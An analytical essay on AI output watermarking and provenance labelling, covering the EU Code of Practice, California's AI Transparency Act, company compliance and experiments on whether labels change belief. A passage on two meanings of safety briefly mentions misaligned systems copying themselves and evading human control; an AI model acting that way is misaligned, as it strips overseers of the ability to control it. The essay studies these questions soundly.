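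In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that gives companies a recognised way to comply. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, one section is for providers of AI systems, and the other is for organisations that use them and sets rules for visibly labelling deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, both judged the code adequate.

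Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all agreed to the code, according to the Australian Computer Society. Anthropic put the total number of signatories at around 190. Indicator counted 82 for the provider section, in which companies agree to build a detector.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duty. It requires generative AI providers that have at least a million monthly users and are accessible in the state to offer a public detector. California has also passed a law that will require large online platforms to show users any provenance information a file contains. That law addresses the failure that the platform tests exposed and the 2023 commitments did not cover.

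Early compliance was patchy. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies that appeared to meet California's size threshold. They found no dedicated public tool for seven of the companies. Only one of the six tools they found correctly identified every test image from its own company's generator.

The December deadline has had at least one visible effect. By early December, Anthropic's list of models with text watermarks included many released before August, including Claude Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control the model's word choice. It is too early to tell how many other providers met the deadline.

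### How much did the promise cause?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's own explanations indicate that they watermark text because of the EU AI Act, rather than to keep the 2023 promise. Anthropic says it is watermarking Claude's text "to comply with the EU AI Act", and that it does so worldwide only because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also presents the company's text watermark as a response to the Act. OpenAI's choice of regions is even better evidence than its explanation, because the company would probably not have left the watermark off by default everywhere else if it had thought text watermarks worthwhile for their own sake.

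Google is an exception. By 2024 it was watermarking Gemini's text, which the promise did not cover and no law yet required. Google does its own watermarking research, so it may simply have found this easy and useful.

There is a better case that the promise led companies to mark images. OpenAI adopted Content Credentials in 2024, the year after it signed and two years before the EU duty applied. But the US election and the adoption of the EU AI Act, both in 2024, may also have influenced the decision, since companies could see what the Act would require. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other organisations had begun developing the Content Credentials standard in 2021, two years before the commitments.

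Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should have reported, six months after signing, what they had done for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Without such reports, it seems most plausible that the promise encouraged work on images that was already under way. The same companies scored low on model weights, a commitment they signed on the same days, which is another reason not to give the promise much more credit.

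Public detectors look more like a product of the law. In July 2023 the companies promised tools to check their content, but for close to three years the public had little to use. OpenAI then opened its page less than three months before the EU and Californian duties began, and Google opened its website two months after they began. Neither company has attributed its image detector to these laws, though, and sharing SynthID may have made a public tool more useful.

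### Is the promise still in force?

The more natural reading of the commitments is that the promise on marking has not expired. The commitments last only until regulations cover "substantially the same issues", and that clause refers to the commitments together. Article 50(2) covers everything the companies promised on marking and more, but it does not cover the security of model weights, which the companies also promised.

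A company could reply that each commitment ends when a law replaces it. But the clause leaves unclear whether a European law counts, and California's act applies in only one state and only to large providers.

The answer would matter most if a company wanted to stop marking images in places where the law doesn't require it. OpenAI already limits its text watermark to places where the law requires one.

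## Does this work belong in an AI company's safety programme?

Marking AI output belongs in a safety programme if safety includes harms that people already suffer from AI, such as deception by fake images. If safety means preventing catastrophes from highly capable AI systems, marking contributes very little. Much of the dispute comes from people using "safety" for both. Marking also has limits against present harms. Experiments suggest that labels change beliefs only modestly, and a deceiver can avoid them by choosing a tool that doesn't mark its output.

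### Two meanings of safety

Safety work in the first sense protects people from harms that AI already causes, such as cloned voices in scams, sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) and fabricated political pictures. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes two political examples: a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated as breaking news in 2023, and synthetic group portraits that linked the politician Zohran Mamdani to Jeffrey Epstein.

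In the second sense, safety work is meant to prevent severe harm from systems that are highly capable or misaligned (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). Examples include testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or copy itself to other computers.

Marking does almost nothing to prevent the second group of harms. A watermark would not make instructions for producing a pathogen any less effective, and it would not stop a system that was evading human control. A company might use a text watermark to recognise its model's output where that output shouldn't appear. But with a method like SynthID's, the software that picks each word adds the watermark, so someone who stole the model's weights could run the model without watermarking its output.

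OpenAI files its 2026 provenance announcement under "Safety" on its website, while the White House listed the commitment under "Trust". OpenAI says it aims to help people interpret media "with more confidence", which is safety in the first sense. Calling a watermarking team a safety team does no harm unless the team then takes money or staff from work on severe risks.

### Arguments for counting it as safety work

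One argument is that the first company to mark its output could lose customers to rivals that don't, and a joint pledge reduces that risk. Andrew Ng (2023), in *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, pointed out that a business that uses AI to write its marketing may not want readers to know, and that search engines might rank marked text lower. His examples were about text, which the commitment left out, but a designer who sells AI images might have the same worry.

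Harris (2024), who co-wrote California's law and later criticised the platforms' labelling, gave the US Senate an example of this problem from social media. When Facebook reduced the number of viral videos on its platforms in 2018, TikTok met the demand for them. Harris concluded that voluntary promises, including those to the White House, were positive but not enough. His example supports Ng's reasoning but also shows its limit, because a joint pledge removes the penalty only if the relevant competitors sign it, and many smaller image apps never did.

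Ng also liked the provenance commitment because, unlike most of the others, it was measurable. He expected that within three to six months people could see which companies had built a robust watermark, which had built one that was easy to avoid, and which had done nothing. This was harder than he hoped because the commitments didn't define "robust". Still, researchers and journalists have since tested the marks using ordinary accounts, and they couldn't test a company's defences against theft that way. The commitment is therefore a useful check on whether companies keep their word, though keeping an easy promise is weak evidence that a company will keep harder ones.

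OpenAI also argues that shared standards allow other platforms to read its marks. Even *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of C2PA, calls provenance signals "an achievable useful partial step". It seems optimistic to hope, as a supporter might, that agreeing on a file format will make it easier for companies to agree on tests for dangerous capabilities. Every company gains when its files work on other platforms, but a strict capability test could force a company to delay a product.

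### Arguments against

Critics worry that the companies get credit for easy work. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported weak follow-through on several harder commitments. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, said that OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, a risk the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, a possible precursor to self-replication.

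Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that the companies had "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much of the follow-through. The scorecard by Wang and colleagues fits this complaint, since companies scored highest on provenance and lowest on the security of model weights.

None of this shows that marking slowed the harder work. Watermarking and weight security need different specialists, and the companies might have neglected security anyway. The more plausible danger is that legislators who see a new watermark every few months will assume the other commitments are going equally well. Scoring each commitment separately would deal with that without requiring anyone to stop marking.

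Another objection is that people intent on deception will use tools that don't watermark their output. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, accepts this and expects watermarks to be "of limited use in high-stakes settings" such as elections and disasters, where people have to react quickly. He still favours watermarking, with the more modest aim of making evasion difficult for all but the most sophisticated actors.

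The harm may also be smaller than many people feared in 2023. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories are already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user sees few of them, and a small group of very active users consumes most. Making fakes easier to produce would mainly add to the stories that most people ignore. More convincing fakes would also have to compete with a much larger volume of reliable content. They argue that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance in misinformation's favour.

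Later evidence has mostly supported them on elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that AI mattered far less than familiar factors such as politicians' willingness to lie. They also stress that mass persuasion is hard, citing a review of 40 field experiments which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections.

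These arguments are weaker outside elections and outside the wealthy democracies that most of the 2023 evidence came from. Demand doesn't limit fraud, because victims don't seek out the fakes used to deceive them, such as a cloned voice of their daughter asking for money. A sexual deepfake can do great harm even if only the victim's classmates see it. Simon, Altay and Mercier themselves warn that alarm about misinformation can draw attention away from scams and sexual deepfakes, and they support provenance mechanisms for journalists and fact-checkers.

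Marking is also poorly suited to those two harms. An ordinary phone call has nowhere to show a label, and a sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which fake videos hurt politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake, although the damage mostly faded within a week. Labels work best for pictures on social media, where the evidence of large harm is weakest.

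### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels reduce belief in fakes slightly. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI image, either labelled or unlabelled. Labels of all kinds reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

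In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief by only 0.14 standard deviations. If beliefs followed a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile. A "Manipulated" label had nearly twice the effect (0.27), but a watermark can't support that label because it shows only that AI made a picture.

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading AI images, so they couldn't measure how labels affect other posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) included other posts too in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 24 posts each to 1,354 people in the EU and the US, with a mix of true and false claims and of AI-made and human-made images. When a false claim came with an AI image, people correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't.

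Labels also made people less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims shown with real photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none, and the difference was only just statistically significant. They seem to have taken the label as a sign of whether the claim was true. Photographs with false captions are a common form of misinformation, so this side effect could matter in practice.

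A related worry is that once some fakes have labels, people will trust the unlabelled fakes more. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw six AI images and six real news photographs. In the two groups that saw labels, half of the AI images had one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average effects on how authentic people thought an image was were:

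| Type of image | Change compared with people who saw no labels |
|---|---|
| AI image with an "AI-generated" label | −9.1 points (0.27 standard deviations) |
| All unlabelled images | +1.9 points (0.057 standard deviations) |
| Unlabelled real photographs | +2.4 points |
| Unlabelled AI images | +1.1 points (not statistically significant) |

The extra trust in real photographs is welcome, since the events they show did happen. The extra trust in unlabelled fakes might be due to chance, and the sample was too small to tell. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, and it confirmed that labels reduce belief in true claims.

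Not every study finds that labels affect belief. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments on political images in which labels changed people's views of how an image was made but not of whether it was true.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. The arguments shifted support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and telling people that AI wrote them made no significant difference. This doesn't necessarily mean the labels failed, since the researchers had corrected any factual errors and AI authorship doesn't make an argument less sound. But the result suggests that text watermarks will do little to protect people from AI persuasion, even if every reader learns about the watermark.

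### Where extra effort would help

An example with invented numbers shows how labels fail to reach people. Suppose providers mark 60% of synthetic media, 70% of those marks survive, and platforms check 30% of the files with surviving marks and label every one they check. Then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 12.6% of synthetic media has a label.

The following table shows what would happen if someone completely fixed one of the three problems and left the others alone:

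| Change | Share of synthetic media with a label |
|---|---|
| No change | 12.6% |
| Every mark survives | 18% |
| Every provider marks its output | 21% |
| Platforms check every surviving mark | 42% |

Researchers can mainly help by designing watermarks that are more likely to survive, but in this example even a perfect watermark would add only 5.4 percentage points. Policy workers can press for laws that require more providers to mark their output, or require platforms to show the marks they receive. Funders could pay for regular tests of the platforms, or for a tool that lets newsrooms check thousands of files at once.

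Improving checking offers the largest gain here because it has the lowest starting percentage. If platforms already checked 80% of surviving marks, baseline coverage would be 33.6%, and getting every provider to mark would help most, raising coverage to 56%. Anyone choosing between these projects should therefore find out the real percentages first. The platform tests suggest checking is still a serious weakness.

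If a deceiver chooses an unmarked tool, their content has no chance of being labelled, even with better watermarks or more checking. If a careless deceiver uses a popular marked tool, their content has a 21% chance of being labelled, because the mark has a 70% chance of surviving and platforms check 30% of surviving marks. That chance would rise to 70% if platforms checked every surviving mark. Marking protects people mostly by labelling content from careless deceivers.

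Low coverage could also cancel out most of the benefit. Using the estimates from Pawelczyk and colleagues, labels on 12.6% of fakes would reduce average belief in fakes by about 1.1 points out of 100. If the other 87.4% each gained 1.1 points of credibility, the average would rise again by almost 1 point. This calculation is rough, because the gain for unlabelled fakes may not be real and would probably shrink if people rarely saw labels. But it is a good reason to measure what labels do on real platforms before spending heavily on more of them. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* similarly calls on those who build and distribute AI media to share more data on how labels affect audiences.

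Even 100% coverage would do very little to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, so someone who mainly wants to prevent one would spend their time much better on testing for dangerous capabilities or protecting model weights. Someone who mainly wants to reduce deception today has a reasonable case for working on platform checks. If their concern is fraud or sexual deepfakes, they should first compare marking with measures that work whichever tool the offender used, such as delays on suspicious bank transfers and faster removal of sexual images.
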